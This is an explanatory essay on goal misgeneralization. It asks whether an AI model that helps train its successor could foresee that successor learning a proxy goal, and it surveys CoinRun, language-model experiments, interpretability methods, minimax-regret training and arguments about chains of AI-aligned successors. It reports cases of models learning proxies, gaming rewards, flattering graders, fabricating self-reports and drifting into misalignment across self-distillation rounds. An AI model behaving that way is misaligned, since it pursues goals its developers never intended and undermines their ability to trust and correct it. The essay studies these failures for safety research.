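# Can an AI model's knowledge of itself help it foresee its successor learning the wrong goal?

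## How a trained model can learn the wrong goal, and what its author controls

Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained system, in conditions that differ from its training, competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. This can happen even when the developers rewarded exactly the right behaviour, because the system learned a different goal that earned the same rewards during training. Researchers settled on the term around 2022, and many of the early examples come from simple video games.

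The problem has a newer form because AI models now help to train other AI models. In January 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new constitution for Claude, a document describing the values it wants the model to have. The company explained that Claude writes several kinds of training data from this document and ranks possible responses, and that this material can be used to train future Claude models. Claude is therefore already a part author of its successor. A successor here is a new and usually more capable model whose training an earlier model helps to design. The author is whoever chooses the successor's training data and feedback, whether an AI or a team of people.

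An AI author might have two advantages over a human one. It might know its own values and training history better than any outsider does, and it might run many cheap experiments. Whether either would help it foresee a successor learning the wrong goal depends on how models come to learn wrong goals.

### Training by examples and by feedback

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them step by step so that the network's outputs score better on some measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually pre-train a base model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, then refine it in a second stage.

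Two methods matter in that second stage. Fine-tuning on examples trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of demonstrations, so that its outputs come to resemble them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right.

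Neither method inserts a goal into the model. The author has an intended goal for the successor, but the training algorithm uses only examples and scores. A proxy goal is a different goal that produces equally good results in training but different behaviour elsewhere. It can go unnoticed as long as the model encounters only the kinds of situation it was trained on. Problems start with distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

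Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She used to meet her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book restaurants" and "arrange what she prefers" led to the same actions during training. When the pandemic arrives, she wants video calls instead. An assistant that learned the first goal keeps booking restaurants, and might even try to persuade her to go.

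### Two settings that fit the same data

Shah and colleagues describe the general case using a model that is a function f_θ from inputs to outputs, where θ stands for all its parameter values. Training searches for a θ with a high score on the training data, s(f_θ, D_train). Suppose that two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on D_train but behave differently on later data, D_test. The training score cannot distinguish them. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial parameter values, and on the model's inductive bias, which is the tendency of a learning method and architecture to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

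Their toy example has only three parameters, which are the weights an assistant gives to cost, number of stops and flying at night when it books flights. The assistant learns these weights from Alice's past choices, then picks the flight with the highest weighted total. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. The weights 1, −5 and 2 describe somebody who enjoys paying more and flying at night. The first three rows below show one choice from the training data, and the last two show a choice the assistant might face later.

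| Flight | Alice's true weights (−1, −5, −3) | Other weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Training: cost 7, non-stop, night (Alice took this one) | −10 | 9 |
| Training: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Training: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Later: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| Later: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights reproduce Alice's training choice, because her dislike of stops decided it. When both flights are non-stop, the two sets produce different choices, and the second selects the flight she would hate. The training score can't show which set the assistant learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general version as a lemma that an agent may learn to pursue the wrong goal if the training environment leaves open which of several goals is meant.

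The definition requires the model to stay competent in new conditions. If it breaks down instead, that is an ordinary failure of capability, and usually a less dangerous one. The definition also concerns only behaviour. Shah and colleagues do not require the model to represent the goal internally, so a model can act on a proxy goal without containing anything that it could look up and report.

### Why this is different from giving the wrong feedback

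Developers can also reward the wrong thing, a failure known as specification gaming or reward misspecification. A model that exploits a badly designed reward scores highly while doing something its developers never wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback was correct but fit more than one goal, and the model would score badly if someone applied the original reward to its behaviour in the new situation. The remedies differ because an author who finds a faulty reward can correct it, while ambiguous data has no faulty item to correct.

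*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) gives a clear example in language models. Every item in its biased multiple-choice training set was factually and logically sound, but the correct answer was always option A, and the models learned to choose by position.

Real cases can be harder to diagnose. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the feedback itself may have favoured the bad answer. Shah and colleagues leave the diagnosis open, which seems right.

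### CoinRun

In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which the player starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agents saw only the screen's pixels and trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels, so they couldn't rely on memorised moves. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, against a wall.

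The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going right had earned exactly as many points as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues had created the ambiguity themselves, but they still had to run further tests to find out what the agent had learned. It might have been heading for the wall or just heading right, so they built levels with a wall it could pass through. The agent kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the part of it that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so one training process had produced different proxies in two parts of the same agent. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a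 Little Help From a Mentor*, later found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents pursued the coin far more often, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for game levels where the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour. More broadly, a distinguishing case is any situation where the two goals differ in this way.

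CoinRun agents are tiny by present standards and have no language, so they could not have told anyone their goals. The same pattern also appears in language models, even during in-context learning, when a model adapts to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues that each required asking for two unknown values before working out a sum. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?"

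### What the author chooses

The author of a successor chooses the training data, the feedback and the tests. The data determine which situations appear in training and what a good response to each looks like, and the tests determine the situations in which anyone will look for a proxy goal before the model goes into use. But the author does not choose which solution training arrives at when several fit. Langosco and colleagues argue that the preconditions for goal misgeneralization are easily met, since nearly every complex task offers some proxy, and that the outcome therefore depends mostly on inductive bias. In one of their maze games, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line, in levels that did not favour colour over shape. When it was then offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

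An author has some indirect control over a language model's inductive bias, because the model's earlier training shapes it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a test for language models similar to CoinRun. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One possible motive is to follow a charter, a set of rules about skill and fair turns with no mention of money. The other is to hire the cheapest crew. In all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, both motives led to the same choice of crew. Before fine-tuning, some models had trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

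On new cases where the motives conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, followed the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the profit documents. After unrelated documents, it followed the charter 37% of the time and chose the cheapest crew 55% of the time. The same fine-tuning data produced opposite motives, depending on which documents came before it. This effect is unreliable, however. In the smallest model tested, the documents made no difference, and the model chose the cheapest crew about four times in five.

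It is also easy to lose. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposing motive. The charter model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. The profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92% but still slightly ahead of the charter's 38%. Most of these figures come from a single training run per condition, so small gaps mean little, but the drop from 90% to 13% is large, and the effect recurred in their other larger models.

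A few distinguishing cases can thus teach a model the intended goal, as in CoinRun, or the wrong one if the wrong cases get into the data. In both experiments the researchers knew the rival goal beforehand because they had designed it, but an ordinary author has no list of rival goals. Shah and colleagues call this the core difficulty with diverse training data, because somebody has to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity, including all the features of the world that never varied during training, such as the absence of a pandemic.

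### Three abilities that foresight might rest on

"Could an AI foresee this better?" runs together abilities that can come apart.

The first is knowing one's own values. Self-knowledge here means a model's ability to correctly state its own values, dispositions or training history. This knowledge counts as privileged if an outside observer with the same information could not match it. A model that knew it had learned a proxy goal in training would have evidence about what similar training might do to a successor.

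A model could describe its own values perfectly and still be wrong about what a given dataset will do to another network, because predicting the results of training is a separate skill. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, fine-tuned models on one value at a time, measured how their adherence to other values changed, and compared ways of predicting those changes before training. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the changes, while similarity between patterns of activity inside the model, recorded as it applied the values, had a correlation of 0.45. Understanding what a value means is apparently a poor guide to what training on it does. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples causes broad bad behaviour, is a well-known case of training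 having an effect people didn't expect.

The third ability is checking by experiment. An author can train successor candidates, which are trial models for testing a choice of data or feedback, and examine what they do. This requires computing power and a good idea of where to look, but no self-knowledge. A CoinRun training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, and Baines and colleagues mostly did one run per condition because more would have taken too much time and compute.

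The comparison in each case is with human authors, which is a stricter standard than whether an AI can do the task at all. If nobody, human or AI, thinks of a distinguishing case, the successor may well learn the wrong goal, but the AI author is no better or worse placed than a human one. Human authors can also make use of AI models. They can record a model's internal activity, as Liu and colleagues did, have AI agents run their experiments, or ask the model for input, as Anthropic did with earlier versions of Claude when writing the constitution.

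## The case that an AI author has an advantage in knowing itself

To keep a successor from learning a proxy goal, an author has to identify that goal and then write cases that distinguish it from the intended one. Identifying the goal can be harder than writing the cases. In CoinRun, moving the coin was easy, but somebody first had to suspect that its position mattered. A human author looks for possible proxy goals by imagining how a very different kind of system might interpret the training data. An AI author was itself trained in a similar way, so it might find some by examining itself.

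An AI author has four possible advantages. It holds the values it wants to pass on, it may know which data and feedback shaped it, it may find a successor's internals easier to read, and it may have access to its own weights. A model could have any one of these without the others, and human developers can also use some of them. AI authors would also be fast and numerous, but that matters more for experiments than for self-knowledge.

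### Judging new cases by values it already holds

Human developers have to write down what they want, in a constitution or instructions for raters, and no such text covers every case. An AI author that already has the intended values can judge the cases the text leaves out, much as a fair-minded person doesn't need a separate rule for every dispute.

The author would start from a training case and change one feature at a time, such as making the customer rude or having nobody check the work. It would record what it would do in each variant, then look for simple rules that fit all the original cases and apply them to the variants. If a rule gives a different answer from the author's own judgement, it is a candidate proxy goal, and the variant is a distinguishing case for which the author has already recorded the right answer. Given the trading voyages of Baines and colleagues, an author that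 cared about the charter could notice that "hire the cheapest crew" fits every example, then write a voyage on which the cheapest crew has already had more than its fair share of turns.

The developers' values are the ones at stake, but an AI might still be better than the developers at foreseeing that its successor will learn the wrong goal. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) gives one possible reason in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that human goals are complex, ill-defined and hard for humans themselves to see, whereas an AI's objective is a piece of code that it could potentially read and copy into its successor.

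Salib then rejects this argument because of goal misgeneralization. In his example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, but it learns to value bending metal. The first AI then trains a more capable AI on the same objective, and the new one learns to value casting metal. The first AI failed to pass on its goal because it reused the training objective, which was different from that goal.

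This works well against copying an objective but less well against judging cases one by one, because an author judges cases by the values it actually has. The metal-bending AI could write plenty of examples in which bending beats casting, but its developers wanted paper clips. If an AI author has itself learned a proxy goal, its judgements will go wrong in exactly the cases it was supposed to label, which are those where the proxy and the developers' goal differ.

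### Knowing where its own training failed

Developers keep records of the data, feedback and test results, but these don't show which data led to which habit. An AI author might be able to supply that link.

Suppose an AI author notices that it writes longer answers than people need. It remembers or infers that raters in its own training tended to prefer the longer of two answers. It then checks the data planned for its successor, finds that the longer answer wins nearly every comparison there too, and identifies "write at length" as the proxy goal. The cases that distinguish this goal from the intended one are questions whose best answer is one line, each paired with a long answer that gets a low score.

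A fault the author finds in itself is a better lead than one it makes up, because similar training has already produced that fault once. A list of such faults would at least give the author somewhere to start.

However, training changes a model's weights without giving the model a record of the process. The author may have read published accounts of its training, or its developers may give it their logs, but a human can read the same documents. The author could have privileged self-knowledge only in working out what in its training caused a habit. The evidence on how much privileged self-knowledge models have is mixed, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models.

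### Reading a successor that works in a similar way

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a post from September 2025, suggests in passing that an AI might find another AI's internals easier to interpret than a human would, because the two AIs might "think" in the same language. Some experimental evidence now supports this.

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, which make up the model's internal activity. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fed patterns of activity from one model, the target, into a second model, the explainer. They trained the explainer to describe the kind of text that sets off each pattern, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the target's real activity.

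The target was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When a copy of the same model did the explaining, its predictions correlated with the real activity at about 0.50. Llama-3-8B, the previous release, did almost as well at 0.49. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from another company, reached 0.21, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.34 at best. Similarity to the target therefore seems to matter more than capability. The Llama-3-8B result is the most relevant here, because an AI author would be reading its successor rather than itself.

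Another test by Li and colleagues comes close to a search for proxy goals. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" added at the end, and trained explainers to predict what Qwen would answer without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen got this exactly right 83% of the time, and a trained Llama 58%. Qwen without the training was right 9% of the time. It hardly ever predicted that its answer would change, although it did in about half the cases.

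An author could use both methods on a successor candidate. It would look at what is active inside the candidate during high-scoring answers and check which part of the input each answer depended on. If the answers depend on a part unrelated to the intended goal, such as a hint, that suggests what the proxy goal is. The distinguishing cases then leave that part out or make it point to the wrong answer.

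*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that results like these follow from the architecture and are not evidence of introspection, because a model already works in its own internal representations, while a different model must first translate them. This seems plausible, and it doesn't matter to an AI author that only wants to interpret its successor well. But it weakens the case that an AI author has an advantage over human ones. Li and colleagues, who are human, got these explanations by training a copy of the model to produce them. Any developer with access to the older model could use it to interpret the newer one in the same way.

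They also tried a large explainer on a small target, while an AI author would usually face a successor more capable than itself.

### Opening its own weights

A model's weights are stored in a file, so an AI author with permission to use that file could copy itself, change the copy and compare the two. No human can do this with her own brain. The AI would need tools to do it, because a model can't inspect its weights directly as it runs.

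*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the comparison as θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ, where θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning, θᵢ for the weights afterwards, and τᵢ for everything the fine-tuning changed. The equation is simple, but τᵢ is a list of billions of numbers, and it is hard to turn that list into a sentence.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report how fine-tuning has changed it. Researchers fine-tune many versions of a model, each with a known change, and use them to train an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights. They then attach the adapter to a version that wasn't used in its training, and that version describes its own change. In two demonstrations, the method uncovered hidden behaviours and summarised knowledge gained from fine-tuning.

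With such an adapter, an author could fine-tune a candidate on the planned data and ask it what had changed. If the data was meant to teach the charter but the candidate replied "I now prefer the cheapest crew", the author would know what the proxy goal was before the successor went into use. The author would then write cases in which the charter requires a more expensive crew.

An adapter learns from changes that people could already describe, so it may miss an unfamiliar one. It works only on fine-tuned versions of a single base model, which rules out a successor trained from scratch. The model can also make up these self-reports, a serious enough problem that researchers have added another round of training to reduce it.

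Salib's more basic objection is that a model's learned goals are spread across billions of parameters. Having the parameter file doesn't mean being able to interpret those goals, and an AI would have to interpret them before it could bind its successor to them. Human developers have the same file, and interpreting the goals is one of the main obstacles for them too.

### A successor that should admit uncertainty

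Suppose an author wants its successor to admit when it doesn't know something. In the training data, the grader is always pleased when the successor admits it is unsure and when it plainly states an answer it knows, perhaps because the questions come from careful users who want to know what they can rely on. Every score is correct, but the goals "say how sure you are" and "say what pleases the grader" fit the data equally well.

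The successor could easily learn to please its grader instead. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introduction to AI alignment, compares honesty with a goal much like pleasing the grader, "say what the user believes is true". That goal is about as simple as honesty and predicts reward better, because human feedback contains predictable mistakes. In data without mistakes, the two goals predict reward equally well, and inductive bias determines which one the model learns. A few grading errors would favour pleasing the grader.

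An AI author needs more than the right values to foresee its successor learning the wrong goal. An author that values honesty would give the right answer if asked about an impatient user, but nothing prompts it to think of one.

The AI author needs to know what its own admissions of uncertainty depend on. It might find that it says "I'm not sure" more often to a cautious user than to one in a hurry, even when it is equally likely to be wrong. Its hedging would then depend on the listener as well as on its own confidence. If it also knew that the two had always gone together in its training, that would explain its behavior and give it a reason to look for the same pattern in the successor's data. A test like the one with the hints could check this by removing the sentence that reveals what the user hopes to hear and seeing whether the answer changes.

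The author can then fill in the combinations that the data lacked.

| Does the successor know the answer? | What would please the grader? | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Where the case comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | An admission of uncertainty | Admit it | Admit it | Original data |
| Yes | A plain answer | Answer plainly | Answer plainly | Original data |
| No | A confident answer | Admit uncertainty | Bluff | Added |
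| Yes | A hedge | Answer plainly | Hedge | Added |

In one of the added cases, a traveller at the gate demands a yes or no about a visa rule the successor doesn't know, and the successor should say so. In another, a reader who distrusts machines that sound certain asks for the year of the Battle of Hastings, and the successor should answer 1066.

The original grader cannot score these cases by its own preferences, because that would reward the proxy goal. The author needs separate evidence of what the successor knows. It could, for instance, ask the successor the same question many times and check whether the answers are correct and consistent. Mistakes here would be serious, because even a small share of bad examples did great damage in Baines and colleagues' experiment.

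Many human developers would also think of this proxy goal, because models that tell people what they want to hear are a familiar problem. An AI author would have a real advantage if its hedging turned out to depend on something nobody had suspected, such as the length of the question.

### Aligning a slightly more capable successor

All four advantages are greatest when author and successor are alike, which is one reason to keep each step from author to successor small. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity. They stress that such an AI's situation would be very different from anything in its training.

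The post answers that no single system has to cover that distance. Humans need only align an AI roughly as capable as themselves. That AI aligns a slightly more capable one, which aligns the next. The task need not become much harder, because the overseers improve together with the systems they oversee. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* had made a similar argument, on the grounds that judging work is usually easier than producing it.

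A weaker AI could still grade a stronger one. In the post's example, an AI that can be trusted with research tasks that take a human expert 12 months has to train a successor for 24-month tasks. Many copies of the weaker AI could share the work of scoring one copy of the successor. Or the weaker AI could collect hard forecasting questions about past events, withhold the answers, and use them to mark the successor's attempts, even if it could not have answered the questions itself.

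In October 2025 the AI researcher Leo Gao framed the argument as a proof by induction. The base case is that the first AI in the chain is aligned. The induction step is that each AI can create and align its successor. If both hold, every later AI is aligned.

Gao said this assumed that AI able to start the chain is close at hand and looks much like present models, an assumption he thought was probably false. Under that assumption, he considered the base case either met or not very hard to meet, since current models mostly try to do what people ask. After that, he said, the outcome depends on how good model n−1 is at aligning model n, and human skill at alignment no longer matters much.

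Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that Anthropic expects each version of Claude could one day build the next without human involvement.

### Errors that add up, and errors that later models repair

Each step here succeeds with some probability p, whereas the step in a mathematical induction always holds. If the steps are independent, the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ. At 95% per step, the chance of success is about 60% over ten steps and about 49% over fourteen. For ten steps to have a 95% chance overall, each would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

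Commenting on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Vaniver raised this objection with a figure of 98% per step, which gives about 82% after ten steps. Vaniver added that the calculation assumes the first AI is aligned, and that people shouldn't mistake a system that is not yet dangerous for an aligned one.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one method of alignment either works for every generation or fails at the first, then ten steps are no riskier than one, and the chance stays at 95%. But p may fall as the models improve. Vaniver thinks that different levels of capability bring different kinds of problem, and doubts that an overseer that no longer makes up facts would be much better at dealing with the next problem, such as flattery. The review *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly argues that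 when the system that selects successors changes, guarantees established for the old one need checking again.

Small errors can build up. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models to imitate the answers they gave when a request came with a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent". At the start, the models handled every harmful training request safely, but after many rounds they would help with most of the harmful requests in a separate test. However, nobody checked and corrected the models between rounds, which a careful author would do.

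The main reply to the objection that errors compound is that later generations can correct them. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of losing the intended goal, but a generation that has lost it has a 20% chance of producing a successor that regains it. After ten steps, the chance that the model has the intended goal is about 81%, compared with 60% without correction, and it never falls below 80% however many generations follow. If the chance of correction is only 1%, the chance that the model has the intended goal is 62% after ten steps and keeps falling.

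*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, on why a model with the wrong goal might build a successor with the right one. He accepts that agents generally prefer to build agents that share their own preferences, so a distorted copy of human preferences would probably persist or drift further. But a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction and helps its overseers apply it, prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if its own are slightly off. Errors would then shrink over the generations, as long as the first models were close enough. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes a similar claim about following instructions.

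*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that the supposed pull towards good behaviour is essentially ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find a problem, understand it and design a fix. If so, nobody would find a problem to fix in a proxy goal that passes every test. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI that reflects on its goals will revise them according to the drives it has, and those may not lead back to what humans wanted.

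A sixth-generation model may describe its own values perfectly and still not know that they have changed, unless it can compare them with a fixed reference. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for AI systems that improve themselves, therefore measures each new model's drift from the first model in the chain rather than from the one just before it, so that small changes can't add up to a large one unnoticed. Even then, the comparison will find a proxy goal only if it includes a case where that goal leads to different behaviour from the intended one.

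## The case that no author can foresee which goal training will produce

Even if Alice, from the flight-booking example, could state her own three weights exactly, she couldn't tell which weights her assistant had learned. Those depend on the training algorithm, and her preferences contain no information about it.

An AI author is in the same position. Its values determine which answers count as right, but several goals can fit those answers, and the values don't settle which one training will produce. This is the underdetermination argument. Knowing its values more exactly doesn't help the author until it writes cases that distinguish between those goals. To do that, it has to think of a rival goal, or at least of a situation where a rival goal would lead to a different answer.

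The lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covers only training strategies that are indifferent between agents that perform equally well. Real training algorithms are not indifferent, so an author might learn which solutions they favour. An author might also examine the trained model's internals and judge the model by them. Most of the disagreement is about whether an author can do either.

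### Biases that change with size and design

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to judge whether strings of parentheses were correct. Every correct string in training was properly nested, such as `(()())`, and every incorrect one had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Two rules therefore gave the same answer on all the training data: "the numbers are equal" and "the string is nested". They give different answers on a string such as `))((`, which has equal numbers but is not properly nested.

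All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they differed on the strings that distinguish counting from nesting. One-layer models never learned nesting, and two-layer models leaned towards it more than three-layer models did. Weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting. An author who had studied only the two-layer models might have concluded that weight decay favours nesting, which is false for three-layer models.

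The experiment also produced a rule that nobody had built into the data. On the distinguishing strings, some one-layer models trained without weight decay checked only whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. That rule doesn't fit the training data, since it misjudges half of the incorrect strings. The models must have suppressed it on familiar strings and used it on unfamiliar ones, perhaps because it was left over from early in training. An author who searches for proxy goals by listing simple rules that fit every training case would therefore have missed it.

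Small design changes can also alter what a network learns easily. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained over 6,000 small language models while varying the activation function, a simple curve that the network applies to numbers as it computes. One standard curve worked better for language and code, and another worked better for maths. Tuning the curves to a particular dataset improved results on all seven datasets tested, even though only 128 numbers defined each model's set of curves. But models with curves tuned on maths did worse at language and code than models with standard curves.

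Teney and colleagues add that researchers can compare the inductive biases of two architectures precisely only by training both and comparing the results. Their experiments measured how well models learned, however, not which of several goals they picked up. They also note that the leading language models have remarkably similar architectures. A successor that is mostly a larger version of its author may differ from it less than these experiments suggest.

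### Chance differences between training runs

The outcome can vary even when the design is fixed. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained 100 models on the parentheses task, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Most learned to count parentheses, and some learned to check nesting. An author with complete knowledge of the data and the architecture could have estimated the odds of each rule, but could not have predicted which one a particular run would learn.

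Training may give more consistent results in larger language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models with different random starts disagree about the next word or word fragment. Late in training, the disagreement shrank again in larger models, and faster the larger the model, but it did not in the smaller ones. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports highly consistent training across fifty runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, apart from some outliers.

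These results are more reassuring about average behaviour than about goals, because two models can agree almost everywhere and still differ in the rare situation that separates the intended goal from a proxy. The parentheses models also agreed almost perfectly, but they differed on `))((`.

### Options that no training case contained

People build a more capable successor partly so that it will find strategies its author didn't. In Salib's example, this is how a metal-bending AI ends up with a successor that prefers casting. An author can't write a training case about a strategy it has never thought of.

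It may also be unable to label the cases it does think of. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a model that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Every label is right, because the training programs are simple enough for the engineer to check. The model could learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would conclude. The programs that distinguish these goals have bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the engineer can't label them correctly.

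A more capable AI author could label harder programs, but its successor would presumably later encounter code too subtle for even that author to label. The author could plant bugs itself so that it would know the right answer, but it can plant only the kinds of bug it can think of.

### A small gap in training, a large one in use

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* turns part of this argument into a formal model. An agent's score in each case lies between 0 and 1, and its regret is the best possible score minus the score it actually gets, both measured by the intended goal. The model then has three quantities:

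- α is the share of distinguishing cases in training.
- β is the share of distinguishing cases in use.
- C is a threshold for how much the proxy goal can cost. In a distinguishing case, some way of pursuing the proxy perfectly has a regret greater than C.

In all other cases, any agent that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one, so its regret is zero.

Take α = 0.001, β = 0.9 and C = 0.9. (C can't be 1, because regret would then have to exceed 1, and the whole scale runs only from 0 to 1.) Now consider an agent that always pursues the proxy, in the way that does worst by the intended goal:

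- Regret in training: at most 0.001 × 1 = 0.001
- Regret in use: more than 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

In training, this agent scores within a thousandth of a perfect score. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within a margin ε of it. The paper's first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, training could produce the proxy-pursuing agent.

The theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible, but it has no term for inductive bias, which would determine how likely that outcome is. The paper's experiments give some idea of the likelihood. In one maze game, a simulated mouse earned its reward by reaching cheese, which was usually in the top left corner. Under ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels. In a second game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough.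 For CoinRun, 2% had been enough. An author deciding how many distinguishing cases to write would have struggled to guess these figures.

### Finding the cases without naming the proxy

Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels, so rare levels have little effect. Minimax-regret training adds a second program, called the adversary, which chooses levels to maximise the agent's regret while the agent learns to minimise it.

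Suppose that the mouse has learned to go to the corner. Levels with the cheese in the corner produce no regret, so the adversary doesn't select them. Levels with the cheese elsewhere produce high regret, so the adversary repeatedly returns the ones it finds to training. These levels soon make up much of the training, and going to the corner no longer reliably earns reward, even if nobody suspected that the mouse would learn to do that.

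In the ideal case, this guarantees a limit on the agent's regret in use. An agent that plays every level perfectly has zero regret whatever the adversary chooses, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix it meets in use. With ε = 0.001, its regret in use would be at most 0.001, whereas the proxy-pursuing agent's was above 0.81.

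The experiments came fairly close to this. One adversary replayed high-regret levels it had sampled, and a more flexible one also edited them slightly. In the corner game, both prevented the problem when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed at that share. The best version of the flexible adversary prevented it in all three games at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

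But that version relied on a program the researchers had written to solve each maze exactly, because calculating regret requires knowing the best possible score. Without such a program, the adversary had to use the highest score the agent had ever achieved on the level. This estimate failed in the third game, in which the mouse collects keys to open chests and only the chests earn a reward. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so "collect every key" worked well. On the distinguishing levels, with 10 keys and 3 chests, the mouse rarely got a high score by chance. The estimate was therefore too low, the regret looked small, and the adversary passed over those levels. With this estimate, the flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

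The method also fails if training contains no distinguishing levels and the edits can't create any, because the adversary then has nothing to find. The guarantee covers only the set of levels that somebody specified beforehand, and a successor's unforeseen strategies could well involve situations outside that set.

Finally, the method assumes a reliable reward for the intended goal in whatever strange level the adversary finds. That is easy in a maze, because the program has the cheese's location. For a language model, somebody has to judge the right behaviour in an odd situation. An AI author with good values could help with this, but it would be scoring cases that a search had already found, so it would need judgement but not foresight.

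### Why an AI might fear its own successor

Salib builds on the underdetermination argument. He argues that if an AI can't be sure what its successor will value, it has the same reason to fear a more capable successor that humans have to fear a more capable AI.

Tying both AIs to a shared objective function would fail for the same reason as copying it, because the first AI may not care about that function. Salib compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, and people came to value food and sex. They have since learned about natural selection and still don't put their genes first. Salib also thinks that training favours concrete proxies because they are easier to plan around. For example, deciding what to do in the morning is easier when thinking about food than when thinking about how many descendants one will have.

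Salib concludes that aligning a successor is roughly as hard for an AI as for humans. Whether the AI would build one anyway depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system. "Danger" here means danger to humans from an AI that doesn't already share their goals, and Salib assesses it before considering how likely each order is.

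| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
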